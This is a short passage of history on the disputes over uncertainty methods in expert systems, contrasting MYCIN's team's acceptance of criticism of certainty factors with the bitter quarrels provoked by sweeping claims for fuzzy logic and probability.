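Technical criticism alone seldom led to bitterness. Adams and Heckerman found serious faults in certainty factors, yet MYCIN's team reprinted Adams's critique in their book, and Shortliffe later wrote a paper with Heckerman. MYCIN's builders could accept criticism easily because they had offered certainty factors as a practical device and had listed many of the defects themselves.

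The broadest claims drew the angriest replies. Zadeh presented fuzzy logic as a replacement for the methods of existing expert systems, and Kosko thought it would change civilisation. Probabilists made sweeping claims too, as when Lindley challenged every rival method. Anyone who accepted such a claim had to regard the other side's work as unnecessary. Some supporters of fuzzy logic evidently saw the danger of claiming too much, including the conference organisers who tried to keep Kosko away from the main subject.
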